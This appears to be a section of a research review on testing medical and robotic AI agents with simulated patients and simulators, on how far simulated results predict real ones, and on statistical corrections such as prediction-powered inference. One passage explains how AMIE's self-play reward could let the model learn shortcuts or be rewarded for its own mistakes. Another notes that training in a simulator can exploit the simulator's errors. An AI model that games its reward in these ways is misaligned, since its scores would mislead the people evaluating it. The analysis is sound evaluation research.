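Nagda and colleagues addressed this objection by letting doctors see and hear the patients. Ten American doctors and a video version of AMIE each examined 15 actors playing 100 cases. Clinicians scored every consultation with a 20-point checklist written for that case.

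| Share of checklist points | AMIE by video | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 86% | 78% |
| Observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
| Treatment planning | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 68% |
| Overall | 83% | 68% |

AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the doctors. The actors preferred how AMIE assessed and explained their condition. They tended to prefer the doctors for building rapport, but the difference was not significant. A text version of AMIE scored 75% overall and diagnosed about as accurately as the video version.

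So text chat doesn't fully explain AMIE's lead. However, this AMIE ran on newer models than the one in the first study, and the comparison can't show how much text had hurt the doctors' performance in that study. The doctors also had to keep their own cameras off to match AMIE, which has no face, and this may have made it harder for them to build rapport. AMIE's voice was audibly synthetic, so the actors could probably tell it from the doctors. The statistical tests treated the 100 cases as the sample, so they don't show how much the results would change with ten other doctors.

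AMIE's largest lead over the doctors was in examination. It talked patients through movements, such as holding out their arms, while the doctors often relied on questions, perhaps because they usually examine people in person. Nagda and colleagues say more research is needed on whether such video examinations are worth the time and effort. Some of AMIE's lead therefore depends on how much credit the checklist gives for them. AMIE's developers had also refined it using automated tests with similar checklists.

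Actors can limp or hold their stomachs but can't produce a real rash, so the study left out skin conditions and anything else they couldn't portray. In separate automated tests, some of which used clips from public videos, AMIE scored 3% on nystagmus (involuntary eye movement) and 24% on tremor. Nystagmus is very hard to fake, so a test with actors would be unlikely to reveal that weakness.

### Building a patient from a language model

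The simplest method is to give a language model a patient's record and tell it to play that patient. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method, PsyCPG, for psychiatric patients. A language model first expands an anonymized record into a life story that includes a personality and a social background. A second step checks the story against the record and turns the story into a list of facts.

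Each fact in the ledger has a timeframe and a *disclosure level*, which determines whether the patient volunteers the fact, mentions it when the subject comes up, reveals it only when asked directly, or withholds it at first because it is sensitive. A patient might complain of poor sleep unprompted but admit to heavy drinking only after several questions. The model that plays the patient never receives the name of the diagnosis.

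Two psychology experts compared these patients with a model that had only the raw record. For each of 30 cases, one expert interviewed one version and the other expert interviewed the other. The table shows the number of interviews in which the expert reported a fault.

| Fault | Raw record | PsyCPG |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed too much | 11 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Sounded artificial | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
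| Stated unsupported facts | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Any of five faults | 16 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The experts' first diagnosis was the intended one in 29 interviews with the PsyCPG patients and 24 with the others. Mohammadi and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it could also mean the patients were too typical. The model that writes the life story has access to the diagnosis and its criteria, so it can add clues that a real patient wouldn't provide.

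A patient played by a language model can also contradict its own record. In *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) split each record into short facts, such as a headache that has lasted two weeks, and check the patient's replies against them. If a patient whose record says "non-smoker" mentions smoking, the system blocks the reply and inserts a reminder, which stays in the model's instructions so that the error doesn't recur.

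When the doctor asks about something the record doesn't cover, Gong and colleagues' patient gives a plausible answer that doesn't contradict the known facts. Such an answer could still change what a good doctor should suspect. For example, if the record doesn't include family history, the patient might invent a father who had early heart disease.

### Comparing the replies with those of actors

In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the replies of ten language models playing patients with those of actors. They used transcripts of 21 consultations about breathing problems, with 1,095 exchanges in total, and gave each model the details of the case and the doctor's original lines, one at a time.

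The actors used 12.9 words per reply on average. GPT-4o (11.8) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.2) came close, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used 41.3, and Mixtral-8x7B used 89.7. All ten models had a more varied vocabulary than the actors and kept closer to the doctor's question. They also used fewer interjections, such as fillers and signs of hesitation, averaging between 0.48 and 0.96 per reply compared with the actors' 1.12.

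The models also differed from the actors in emotion. The share of replies that an emotion classifier labelled neutral differed from the actors' share by about 11 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 for GPT-5.2. No model was closest to the actors on every measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the best at conveying the same information as the actors, but it wrote longer replies than they did.

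Because the doctor's lines were fixed, this experiment compares replies rather than whole conversations. It can't show how a patient who reveals too much too soon would change an interview, because the doctor asks the same questions whatever the patient says.

### Patients who recover too quickly

Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, looked at whole conversations with simulated patients who have depression. They tested seven language models with two ways of building a patient, and compared the results with conversations between people. One of their measures is the length of the patient's messages:

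s = 100 · exp(−|ln(c_sim / c_human)|)

Here c_sim and c_human are the average numbers of words used by simulated and human patients. Simulated patients who use twice or half as many words as human patients, on average, score 50. Other measures cover vocabulary, words associated with depression, and how the patient's feelings and story change during the conversation.

The simulated patients wrote messages that were too long and too varied in vocabulary, and they resembled one another more than people do. They also improved too fast. In each of the first 16 turns, over 40% of the human patients were still describing their problems repetitively, with little reflection. The simulated patients began to move beyond this by about the third turn, and their messages soon changed from negative to positive. A therapy agent could look effective with such patients even if it had done little to help.

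A language model also played the counsellor in the simulated conversations, so some of the rapid progress may be due to the counsellor. But Hoang and colleagues found the same pattern with a second counsellor model. The method used to build the patient affected realism more than model size did.

Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated patients, and their preferences agreed closely with PSI-Bench's ranking, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the human conversations came from crowd workers and actors, because clinical recordings are private. Both PSI-Bench and the comparison of breathing cases therefore measure how closely models resemble people in a simulation, and real patients may differ from both the models and those people.

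### Patients who forget and ramble

Real patients often forget when a symptom began or leave out something embarrassing. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) adds these difficulties, called *noise*, to a simulated patient without changing the underlying case. The six kinds of noise affect memory, health literacy, emotion, communication style, willingness to disclose, and reasoning about the illness. Each has five levels, from none to extreme.

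A language model writes each of the patient's replies using the patient's record (without the diagnosis), the conversation so far and the noise settings. A second model extracts the medical claims from the reply, looks up related terms in a medical database and compares the claims with the record. If the record lists chest pain but not diabetes, the patient may say that their chest feels heavy but not that they take a diabetes pill. If a claim fails the check, the first model writes a new reply.

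Mansouri and colleagues tested seven openly available language models as doctors on 300 cases. Each patient had two kinds of noise, at levels from mild to fairly severe. Diagnostic accuracy was 15 to 25 percentage points lower than with ideal patients, and conversations were 34–55% longer. The smallest models lost 1.4 times as much accuracy as the largest.

These results are a reason for caution about scores from simulated patients without this noise, but they don't predict how much accuracy would fall in a clinic. Mansouri and colleagues combined two kinds of noise because one seemed too easy and three made the patients less realistic. They did not base the mixture on how often real patients have each difficulty. The noise also removed some information. When they raised both kinds from none to level three, the share of facts that the patient conveyed faithfully fell from 99.6% to 93.3%.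 Human doctors would probably also do worse with such patients, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the models are worse than doctors at handling confusion.

Tu and colleagues found a similar weakness in AMIE. In fully simulated tests, it handled many patient personalities well but diagnosed patients with low English literacy less accurately.

### Simulated patients as a source of reward

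AMIE's training also used simulated patients. Tu and colleagues had recordings of almost 100,000 real consultations, but these covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. So in each round of training they generated 11,686 new conversations covering 5,230 conditions.

For each condition, AMIE wrote a patient's case file from web pages about typical symptoms, treatments and the people affected. It then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when the conversation was over. Another copy, the critic, had access to the correct diagnosis and told the doctor how to improve. The doctor then repeated the interview with the same patient, and the process ran twice.

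The reward depended on whether the doctor reached the right diagnosis. Tu and colleagues discarded conversations that failed this test and trained AMIE to imitate the rest. For the doctor's side, this amounts to maximizing

Σᵢ Rᵢ log π(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is what the doctor wrote in conversation i, π(yᵢ) is the probability that AMIE would write it, and Rᵢ is 1 for a conversation they kept and 0 for one they discarded. The critic also assessed empathy, professionalism and coherence.

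This reward has two possible weaknesses. First, AMIE played both the doctor and the patient. If it wrongly associated a symptom with a disease, the simulated patient could report that symptom, and the doctor would earn the reward by making the same mistake. The web pages partly guarded against this. Second, the doctor could still see its earlier interviews when it repeated one. Since it already knew the answer to the decisive question, it could ask that question immediately, and AMIE would then learn to imitate a shortcut that wouldn't work with a new patient.

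Tu and colleagues report that the critic's feedback improved the simulated conversations, according to an automated rater. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* is the *Nature* version of the three-visit study. Its supplement compares models for the later version of AMIE before and after medical training, which included simulated conversations and feedback from people and language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patients in all 100 cases and rated the visits. The table shows the share it rated favourably.

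| Measure | Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same model after AMIE's training | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no AMIE training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 84.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Confirms that the patient understands | 77.3% | 80.7% | 96.0% |
| Escalates appropriately | 94.0% | 89.7% | 98.3% |
| Appropriate management plan | 79.0% | 72.3% | 93.7% |

The training improved the interviews but made the management plans and escalation decisions worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer general-purpose model, did better on all four measures without this training, though its advantage may be partly an artefact because it was rating its own work. In another automated test from the supplement, an earlier Gemini model chose management plans written by Gemini over the cases' reference plans 75–95% of the time on average.

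## Do medical agents that do well with simulated patients do well with real people?

Medical agents can do much worse with real people than with simulated ones, depending partly on what the people have to do. In an Oxford experiment, members of the public had to describe a medical case to a language model and draw their own conclusions from its answers. They did far worse than simulated users. Google's AMIE, which interviews patients itself, included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities for 90% of patients in a Boston clinic.

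### One experiment with real and simulated users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten written cases, such as that of a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache, and acted as if it were happening to them at home. They chose one of five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the best option for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and a participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the list.

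The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full cases and the questions directly, without a user. In another test, they replaced the participant with GPT-4o. They gave it the case and instructed it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. GPT-4o consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions. They ran each case ten times with each model, for 300 conversations in total.

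| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated user with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The participants who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If the participants with a model succeeded a third of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 47% of the time.

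### How the right answer got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of their conversations with people, or 69% on average. So about 26 percentage points of the drop from 94.9% came before the model gave its answer, and at least 34 more came between that answer and the participant's. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better at picking relevant conditions than someone choosing at random from the model's suggestions.

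Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One user with the gallstones case never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

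The models made mistakes too. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

In the most worrying example, two people described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign of such a bleed, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency. A doctor would probably have asked the first person how the headache began.

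### What the simulated users missed

The simulated users reproduced only part of this failure. They named a relevant condition much less often than the models did alone, but at least 26 points more often than real people. When choosing what to do, the simulated users did no worse than the models alone, whereas real people did at least 12 points worse.

The simulated users also poorly predicted which cases people would find hard. Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line relating people's accuracy on each case to that of the simulated users. A slope of 1 would mean people did 10 points better wherever simulated users did 10 points better, and a slope of 0 would mean the simulated scores did not help predict the human ones.

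| Model consulted | Slope, relevant conditions | Slope, best option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.33 ± 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |

For naming conditions, there is no sign of a relationship between simulated and real users' scores. For choosing the best option, the slopes are low partly because the simulated scores were so extreme. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten simulated users chose correctly or none did. A slope of 0.33 means that real people scored about 33 percentage points higher on a case that all the simulated users got right than on one that none did. This helps show which cases are difficult, but the estimates are very uncertain because there were only ten cases per model.

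GPT-4o probably made the task easier because it had the whole case in its prompt and could pass on any detail accurately. Its medical knowledge would also help it recognize the best suggestion, whatever its instructions said. The result applies to this simple kind of simulated patient. Some newer ones hold back facts until the doctor asks, or forget things and ramble.

*The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) describes a more varied simulator based on 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot. It separately models the medical facts, the patient's emotions, their approach to the conversation and their writing style. Fifteen human graders could tell its conversations from real ones only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers tested four language models with five kinds of simulated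 patient, the patient's communication style could significantly change how urgent the models judged a case. The simulator is therefore a more demanding test than a single cooperative patient. But realistic conversations don't necessarily lead to the same decisions as real ones, as the work on simulated customers showed.

The Oxford participants were also acting. They had no pain or fear, and they could forget a symptom that a real patient would still be feeling. The three models are also old, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024, and it appears that no one has directly repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models would probably do better when given the full case, though the tested models had little room to improve at naming conditions. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether such gains would help people who use the models.

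### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients, after earlier studies had used actors. The version in the clinic ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models with no extra medical training, though its developers had refined its instructions using simulated patients and feedback from clinicians.

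One hundred patients completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and medical history, summarized this information so that they could correct it, and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

Another doctor watched each chat live and had to stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if AMIE's advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No conversation met any of these conditions. But 100 conversations are too few to rule out an occasional failure. Even if 3% of such conversations needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of seeing none in 100.

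Supervisors did make remarks to patients three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The clinic had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The study therefore couldn't test whether AMIE would send a seriously ill patient to hospital in time.

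Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. Three doctors reviewed each patient's records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. That diagnosis, or something very close to it, was among AMIE's first seven suggestions for 90% of patients, among its first three for 75%, and its first for 56%.

These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the patient's doctor could read its suggestions before making a diagnosis. In 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced the answer the researchers graded it against. Its accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases, though they may also have been simpler. Its accuracy was still high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed.

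Clinicians who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of their treatment plans. The doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective, probably because the doctors could examine patients and read their medical records. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, also suggest that the doctors benefited from knowing how their own clinic worked. They point out that the study had no group of patients who went without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care.

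AMIE outperformed doctors on most measures in the studies with actors but only matched them in the clinic. In the first actor studies, the doctors were limited to text chat, whereas in the clinic they saw patients in person or by video and could also read AMIE's notes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AMIE did worse because the patients were real.

The patients' opinions are better evidence of a difference between actors and real people. Patients mostly rated AMIE's conversations favourably, but their ratings tended to be lower than the actors', and the largest difference was in trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Actors have no private medical information to protect, so a study with actors is a poor test of this kind of trust. Patients' attitudes to AI in general still improved after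 the chat.

### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

The Oxford participants led the conversation and had to decide what mattered in the model's answers. In Boston, AMIE asked the questions, and the patients didn't have to reach a conclusion because they were about to see a doctor.

The researchers also graded different answers. AMIE's 90% measures how often its own list contained the right diagnosis, while the Oxford figure of under 34.5% measures what participants wrote down afterwards. The closest Oxford equivalent to AMIE's score is the 66–73% of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition. AMIE could list seven possibilities, whereas the Oxford models mentioned about two. With three suggestions, AMIE was right for 75% of patients, much closer to the Oxford models' 66–73%. The comparison is still rough because the Oxford researchers accepted any of several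 relevant conditions, while the Boston researchers required the actual diagnosis.

The Boston study didn't test whether patients could name their likely condition after the chat. They might have done much worse than AMIE, just as the Oxford participants did much worse than the models they used. The study also doesn't show whether patients could have used AMIE's answers to decide whether to see a doctor, since they already had an appointment.

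### When the agent asks the questions

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, tested how much it matters whether the user or the agent leads the conversation. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of an agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version behaved like an ordinary chatbot and left users to decide what to mention. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these covered the standard topics of a medical interview, and two chose their own questions.

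A list counted as correct if its first five entries included the diagnosis the user later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The four versions that asked questions had on average 27.6% higher accuracy than the ordinary chatbot, and each did significantly better. The two that followed a standard interview were right in 77.5% of cases and the two that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement apparently came from asking for more information rather than from any particular set of questions.

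This supports the explanation that many Oxford conversations failed because the model didn't get the information it needed. However, only 1,228 users reported a usable diagnosis, and some may have misremembered or misunderstood what they were told. Breda and colleagues graded the agent's list, as the Boston study did, so their experiment doesn't show whether users understood the list or acted on it sensibly.

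*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 5,960 adults to either an agent that guided them through preparing for a doctor's visit or a chatbot with minimal instructions. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most participants never started a conversation, and the analysis covered the 802 who had an eligible one about their health. Among those who answered a survey, 73.8% of the guided agent's users felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the chatbot's users, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%. The survey measured how patients felt before the visit, so it doesn't show whether the visit went better.

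Clinicians also preferred the guided agent's conversations, but their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings. Tan and colleagues tested for at least a moderate correlation (above 0.3), so a weak one may exist. A simulated patient that reproduced clinicians' ratings perfectly might still be a poor predictor of what patients think.

### Simulations that came before a trial

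AMIE's results with actors came out before its clinic study. Two Chinese trials each reported simulated and real results in the same paper, and one of them allows a direct comparison.

In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether short lessons on how to talk to P&P Care, a health consultation chatbot, made its consultations more useful. They ran the test first with virtual patients and then in a randomized trial with 2,113 people in 11 provinces. In both, they scored how well the conversation showed that the patient understood their own health needs, and other qualities such as whether the consultation was about as long as the patient wanted ("attention").

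| Benefit of the lessons, in points | Virtual patients | People |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of health needs | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| Attention | 1.03 | 0.45 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the lessons would help but overestimated the benefit by a factor of about two. The benefit for awareness also varied with age, from 0.38 points among participants under 40 to 0.76 among those aged 40 and over. The simulation may have overestimated the benefit because a virtual patient may follow every instruction, while a person can ignore a lesson or already know what it teaches.

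The other trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot called PreA. The researchers first compared two versions in a simulated experiment and chose the one designed with patients and hospital staff over one with further training on local medical conversations. They then tested the chosen version with 2,069 patients or their carers at two hospitals. PreA interviewed them for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see.

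Consultations with specialists lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it, a reduction of 28.7%. The patients who used PreA still spent more time in total, because of the chat. Specialists also rated PreA's reports much more useful for coordinating care (3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73), but the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so PreA's could easily score higher.

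PreA did well in simulation and then proved useful in hospitals. But the trial didn't include the version that had done worse in simulation, so it can't show whether the simulation ranked the two versions correctly.

None of these trials shows that talking to an agent made patients healthier. Google Research announced a larger trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and Google says it has since begun. Unlike the Boston study, this trial assigns participants at random, so it should be able to measure what conversational AI adds to ordinary virtual care.

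## How can a small number of real trials correct a simulator's scores?

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still score all of them too high, as Hickok's copy of a robot table did. A tester who needs the real success rate can run a large test in simulation, measure the simulator's average error in a few real trials, and correct for it. With this method, a form of *prediction-powered inference*, the corrected estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, provided that the real trials are a random sample of the tasks. The method saves more real trials when the simulator is better at predicting which ones succeed.

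### Adding the average difference

The tester draws tasks at random from the mix the policy will face. On n of them, the policy runs once in reality, with outcome Yᵢ, and once in the simulator, with outcome fᵢ. These are the paired trials. On N further tasks the policy runs only in the simulator, with outcomes f̃ⱼ. The corrected estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 48% of the time in reality and 66% in simulation. The average difference is −0.18, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.52.

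Over many repetitions of the whole test, the simulator's errors cancel:

E[μ̂] = E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y]

The correction works only if both groups of tasks come from the same mix. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the simulator overestimates success by 10 points on the easy ones and 26 on the hard ones. A random sample would give the right correction of 18 points on average. A tester who ran real trials only on easy tasks, because they are quicker to set up, would subtract about 10 points and overestimate the policy's success by about 8 points.

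The same estimate can be written as 0.48 + (0.70 − 0.66). According to the simulator, the 50 paired tasks were slightly harder than the other 1,000, so the tester raises the real result by 4 points. The simulated runs therefore only adjust for which tasks the tester happened to draw.

### When the correction does harm

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one test. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance as

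Var(μ̂) = σ_f²/N + (σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f)/n

σ_Y² and σ_f² are the variances of the real and simulated outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between them in paired trials. For successes and failures at the rates above, σ_Y² is 0.48 × 0.52 ≈ 0.250 and σ_f² is 0.66 × 0.34 ≈ 0.224. With ρ = 0.6, the standard error is about 0.063, compared with 0.071 from the 50 real trials alone. With ρ = 0.2, it is about 0.088, so the tester would have done better to ignore the simulator. In this example the correction helps only if ρ is above about 0.5.

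Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this problem by giving the simulator a weight, λ:

μ̂_λ = Ȳ + λ(f̃_avg − f_avg)

Ȳ is the average real outcome, f̃_avg the average of the simulation-only runs, and f_avg the simulated average in the paired trials. A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. The estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, and the weight with the smallest variance is

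λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)]

| Correlation in paired trials | Standard error, real trials alone | Full correction | Best weight | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.60 | 0.057 |
| 0.2 | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.20 | 0.069 |

With a weight of 0.60, the estimate in the example becomes 0.48 + 0.60 × 0.04 ≈ 0.50.

Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that when simulated runs are plentiful, the number of real trials needed falls by a fraction of about ρ², or 36% when ρ = 0.6. At that correlation, the 50 paired trials and 1,000 simulated runs are as informative as about 76 real trials, and a million simulated runs would raise this only to 78. Beyond a certain point, a better simulator or more real trials help more than additional simulated runs.

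Here ρ measures whether a single policy fails on the same tasks in simulation as in reality. Robot researchers usually report a different correlation, which compares the average scores of several policies. A simulator might rank policies almost perfectly and still fail to predict which cups a given policy will drop.

The tester must also estimate the weight, usually from the same few real trials. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed outcomes, the weighted estimate is then more accurate than real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2) with n real trials. This threshold is 0.14 for 50 trials and 0.24 for 20. Using the same trials to choose the weight and calculate the estimate can also introduce bias and make the margin of error look too small. A tester can avoid both problems by choosing the weight on one half of the trials,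 applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This raises the threshold for 50 trials to 0.21, so the small gain in the table at a correlation of 0.2 would disappear.

### SureSim

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the full, unweighted correction on a real robot arm. Their method, SureSim, gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, whereas the formulas above are large-sample approximations.

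The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate or in a box. The team collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They tested two policies. One had learned from 200 demonstrations with a tomato and was tested on other objects. The other was π0, which they had trained further on seven objects. The team gave both policies partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

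A difference of a few millimetres in the object's position can decide whether a real run succeeds. For each real starting position, the team therefore averaged 20 simulated runs from positions within a two-centimetre square. This makes the simulated score a steadier prediction without extra real trials.

Each test used 60 paired results, plus up to 700 further simulations for the tomato policy or about 2,100 for π0. Each tomato-policy result was an average over five starting positions, so the 60 results took 300 real runs.

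| Test | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The savings are useful but modest. For the tomato policy, the large-sample formula would predict a saving of over 40%, which is more than was achieved. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the stricter guarantee, because a difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, while a score ranges only from 0 to 1.

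In the last test, π0 almost always succeeded, and the simulator couldn't predict its few failures. The differences between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did, so no number of simulations could help. Giving the simulated scores a weight near zero would have avoided most of the harm. The tester also loses less here, since a policy that nearly always succeeds needs fewer real trials anyway.

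The experiment did not fully meet the method's main condition. The extra simulations used objects from an existing library, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. Badithela and colleagues removed library objects unlike any of their real ones, then assumed that the rest came from the same distribution. In simulation, π0 averaged 0.82 on the models of real objects and 0.77 on the library objects, which lowers the estimate of its real score from 0.83 to about 0.78. If the library's objects are harder, or its models are worse, that adjustment is a mistake.

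Developers often want to know which of two policies is better, rather than how good one policy is. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) points out that recent methods for combining small hardware tests with large simulations don't address this comparison. Chen and colleagues' formulas do, though their case studies are biomedical. If both policies attempt the same tasks, the simulator's usefulness depends on how well it predicts the *difference* between their results on each task. It might predict that difference well but each policy's own results only moderately well, or the reverse.

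### When a correction stops being valid

The correction measures the average error of one simulator, for one policy, on one mix of tasks. It can become wrong if any of these changes.

Further training in the simulator is the most dangerous change, because it can raise the simulated score by exploiting the errors that the correction is meant to remove. In Ranawaka and colleagues' drawer task, the correction for the version of π0.5 trained on real demonstrations would be +40 points. The version trained on simulated demonstrations scored 60% in simulation and 20% on the real robot, but adding that correction to its simulated score would predict 100%.

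Choosing among finished policies causes a milder problem. If a developer corrects the scores of 20 policies and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high because of the optimizer's curse. A few new paired trials of that policy would give a fair estimate.

A new policy needs its own real trials even if it was not trained in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulator scores with intervals that remain valid even if the tester checks them after every trial and stops early, but it too assumes a fixed policy.

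Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, use old trials to train a network that predicts a test's outcome from its starting situation, and use that prediction in place of the simulator's score, f. The network's errors cancel just as a simulator's do, so it can learn from trials with older policies, other places or other robots. The trials that correct its predictions must still come from the current policy and the intended setting, and the network must not have trained on them.

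In one test, the network learned from 1,000 results for each of five earlier versions of a driving policy. The newest version had only 200 results. The method reduced the variance of that version's estimated score by 38.4%, making the estimate as precise as one from about 325 results without the method. In another test, using results from the United States reduced the variance of a policy's estimated accuracy in Germany by 15–20%. The policies never controlled a real car in these tests, and the first test used a full driving simulation in place of real trials.

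If the mix of tasks changes, the tester may be able to reuse the old trials by reweighting them. In the earlier example, the simulator overestimated success by 10 points on easy tasks and 26 on hard ones. If hard tasks rise from half to 80% of the mix, the correction grows from 18 points to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 26 ≈ 23. Reweighting requires enough paired trials of each kind of task, and it can't correct the scores for a kind that nobody has tried in reality.

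When only the simulator changes, the real trial in each pair remains valid, so the tester can rerun the simulated trials and calculate a new correction without running the robot again. But if engineers tuned the new simulator to match those same real trials, it will be more accurate on them than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

### Correcting for simulated users

The same method could correct a customer-service agent's score, using conversations with people instead of trials on a real robot. For each paired task, a person and a simulated customer would each talk to the agent. The average difference in the agent's success would then be used to correct its score from a much larger set of simulated conversations.

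Zhou and colleagues, who put people in the customer's place on τ-bench, recommend something close to this. They advise researchers to compare agents broadly with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. They also recommend reporting whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions still hold. This checks the conclusions but doesn't produce a corrected score. To get one as well, researchers could choose the tasks at random within each domain and level of difficulty, and weight the results by each group's share of the full test.

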